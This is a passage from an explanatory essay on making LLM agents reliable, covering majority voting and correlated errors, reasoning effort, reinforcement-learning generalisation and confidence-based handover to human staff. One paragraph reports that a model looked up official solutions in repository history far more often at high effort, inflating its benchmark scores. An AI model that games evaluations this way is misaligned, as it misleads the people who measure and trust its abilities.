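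The method needs small steps. If each call had to produce 100 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of the calls would be free of mistakes. Although the wrong answers would rarely match each other, the correct answer would take much longer to build up a lead. With single moves, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

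### Votes help only when mistakes differ

Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy and a fixed division into steps. They say they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not find one. A short program could also have solved the puzzle. In early experiments on multiplying long numbers, they also had agents propose ways to divide the problem and vote on them, with promising results. But in open-ended work, it may be unclear what the next step should be or whether two answers mean the same thing.

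The formula also assumes that votes are independent and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Suppose that at one step the model is right only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins 23% of the time, and if it needs a lead of four, 16%. Requiring a larger lead makes the mistake more likely to win, and one such step is enough to ruin the task.

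A milder form of this occurred in the Tower of Hanoi run, where one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. The first two votes were also both wrong more often than independent mistakes would explain. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding any response that was badly formatted or too long, since the model was wrong roughly 10% of the time when its response ran beyond about 700 tokens.

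Different models also make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten language models judge answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They estimate that the ten judges gave only as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The calculation follows from a formula that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives for the variance of correlated votes. If N votes have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

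N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.21, a hundred judges would be worth 4.6, and no number of judges would be worth more than 4.8.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. On a test of Colombian law, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Comparing the vote with the best model is slightly unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until after the test.

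Asking one model the same question many times and taking a vote can even lower accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers from small models with votes over 64 answers and found that voting reduced accuracy on most of the hard science problems. Neither agreement among the answers nor token entropy predicted which problems voting would help.

These tests varied how hard the questions were, not how far they were from the training data, so they are only indirect evidence about unfamiliar situations. But there is good reason to expect shared mistakes there too, because models tend to give the common answer in rare cases, as GPT-4 did when it decoded "owl" as "own". If the airline sets its cancellation limit at 31 hours and the model habitually applies 24, ten copies could all agree on the wrong refund decision.

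### Does more thinking help agents?

Longer thinking produced some of the largest gains on simple symbolic tasks. With a chain of thought, o1 could form acronyms from second letters as well as from first letters, and GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 numbers in a single turn.

The gains for agents are less dependable. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper, presented in 2026, covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. For some models, it compares a high reasoning setting with low or no reasoning, in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of the 36. The abstract makes the stronger claim that higher effort was "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs".

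Even without the ties, 21 out of 36 would be weak evidence that more thinking lowers accuracy. If a higher setting were equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, we would see at least 21 reductions about one time in five. The models were also from 2025, and the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

Newer models have scored higher at higher effort settings. On simulated professional tasks in *OccuBench* (2026), GPT-5.2's score rose from 54.7% with no reasoning to 82.2% at its highest setting. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from 70.2% to 73.8%, but its lowest setting already included some reasoning. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1's average score on financial spreadsheets rose from 86.9 at low effort to 90.1 at maximum effort.

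Even when more reasoning raises an agent's average score, the agent may do worse on a particular task. On 89 command-line tasks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at extra-high effort that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. All eight models failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. But each agent attempted each task only once per setting, and a follow-up with four runs found such reversals about as often as would be expected by chance. The reversals are probably another sign that agents are inconsistent, rather than evidence that extra thinking caused the failures.

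Some of the benefit of higher effort comes from looking up answers rather than reasoning better. In one programming benchmark, the files included a history that could contain the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

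More thinking can't supply a missing fact, such as whether a "pending" refund has gone through. The models also couldn't reliably choose a suitable level of effort from a task's description.

Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if an outside check fails. On the command-line tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from the 83.0% it achieved when always using its highest setting to 88.6%, and cut the cost by 17.4%. Some of the improvement comes from trying twice, since the fixed setting allows only one attempt. The method also needs a reliable checker, and the airline couldn't use it for cancellations unless the check came before the refund.

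### Training on the agent's own attempts

The research on imitation learning showed that an agent that has only copied good examples may not know what to do after its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning addresses this by having the agent attempt many tasks. A program scores the results, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the airline's agent misreads a booking time, looks up the record again and then handles the request correctly. Training will reinforce the second lookup as well as the final answer, so the agent practises recovering from its mistakes.

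This works only if some attempts succeed, because otherwise the program has nothing to reinforce. The agent also practises only on the mistakes that occur in its training environments.

*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained agents on Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku, puzzles that the researchers considered out-of-distribution for the models. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid, and in FrozenLake, the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes. As training went on, pass@1 rose slightly but pass@8 fell.

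An invented example shows how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@8. Before training, an agent has a 20% chance of solving each of ten puzzles, so its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@8 is 83%. After training, it always solves three of the puzzles and never solves the others, so both figures are 30%. The trained agent is more predictable, which an airline might prefer, but it no longer solves the other seven puzzles, so further training has no successes on them to reinforce.

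Those agents were trained and tested in the same environments. According to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), most studies do something similar, which leaves open how well the learned behaviour carries over to new environments. Earlier research gives some reason to worry. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews work in which agents, mostly trained to play games or control simulated bodies, did badly when the levels or the physics changed slightly.

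*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) tested language-model agents in types of environment they had not been trained on. Realistic training environments were not necessarily the best. Training on the puzzle game Sokoban carried over to SciWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, better than training on ALFWorld's household tasks did. The researchers attribute this kind of transfer mainly to how much information the agent has to process in each situation and how much planning the environment requires. Small random changes to the training situations also helped.

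Having the agent write out its reasoning during training didn't always improve its scores in the training environment, but it was important for maintaining its performance elsewhere. Training the agent on examples before reinforcement learning helped it retain the skills the examples covered, but made it generalise less well to areas the examples left out.

These results suggest that an airline shouldn't rely only on simulated customers who resemble its real ones. They are also evidence that reinforcement learning can teach an agent something useful beyond its training tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on unseen ARC-AGI-3 games is further evidence of this, although outsiders can't tell how similar its practice environments were to those games. But an agent that does better on average in a new environment may still fail there sometimes, and training on right-or-wrong rewards can make its confidence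 less trustworthy.

### How many cases must a person take?

If an agent's confidence is informative, a company can let it handle the cases it is confident about and pass the others to staff. If a mistake is R times as bad as a handover, *Act or Escalate?* (2026) sets the confidence threshold at 1 − 1/R, the same rule as for asking a question.

A company with a target error rate instead measures the agent's confidence and results on past cases, then finds the lowest confidence threshold that meets the target. *GLiDE* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the system keeps and selective risk as the error rate among those cases. The company has to balance the two because raising the threshold usually lowers both.

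*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports such measurements for a model that answered 1,218 test questions. The model was not an agent, but its results show what a good confidence signal can do:

| Share handed over | Questions kept | Error rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,218 | 7.3% |
| 20% | 975 | 2.6% |
| 65% | 427 | no errors found |

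The model made 89 mistakes, and 64 of them were in the first 20% of questions handed over. A person reviewing those questions would find a mistake in about one in four, compared with one in 14 if the questions were chosen at random. Reaching a lower target then requires a person to review many more questions, because the remaining mistakes are among answers the model is fairly sure of.

In the last row, where the model is most confident, it made no errors in 427 cases, but its true error rate there could still plausibly be as high as 0.7%. To show with the same statistical confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

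Handover can also work inside an agent's task. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), the system kept 69% of its decisions at a confidence threshold of 0.5. Of those 251 decisions, 250 were valid, and the invalid one did no lasting damage. At that error rate, a task with ten such decisions would include an invalid one about 4% of the time if errors were independent. At a threshold of 0.95, the system kept 44% of its decisions.

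Handover is far less useful when the signal that triggers it is weak. When Li and colleagues flagged every research attempt that ended with a stated confidence below 90%, they caught 76% of the failures. Their figures imply that the rule flagged about 54% of all attempts. A company using it would hand over that share of the work and still get a wrong answer in about 32% of the rest.

The people who receive the difficult cases can make mistakes too. *READY or Not* (2026), which covers the use of agents in companies, argues that the share of cases handed over is therefore not enough to judge a system. The overall error rate is

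share kept × error rate among those kept + share handed over × staff error rate.

If the company hands 20% of the 1,218 questions to its staff and they get 5% of those wrong, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 2.6% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 3.1%. If it needs an overall error rate of 2%, improving its staff's answers won't be enough, because the model's remaining mistakes alone contribute 2.08%.

An uncertain agent can search for information before it asks a person for help. In Han, Buntine and Shareghi's *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024), the agent first answers from memory. If its uncertainty is too high, it searches and answers again, and if it is still too uncertain, it asks a person. In one version, the researchers collected questions that the model had already answered correctly and set the uncertainty threshold so that 90% of those answers fell below it. They report that as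 few as 200 such questions were enough.

A threshold set this way depends on the questions used to choose it. If the airline chose its threshold using requests from before it cut the cancellation window from 24 hours to six, the agent may now be just as confident but wrong more often. The airline would have to keep checking a random sample of the cases the agent doesn't hand over, including those it is most confident about, and reset the threshold when their error rate rises.
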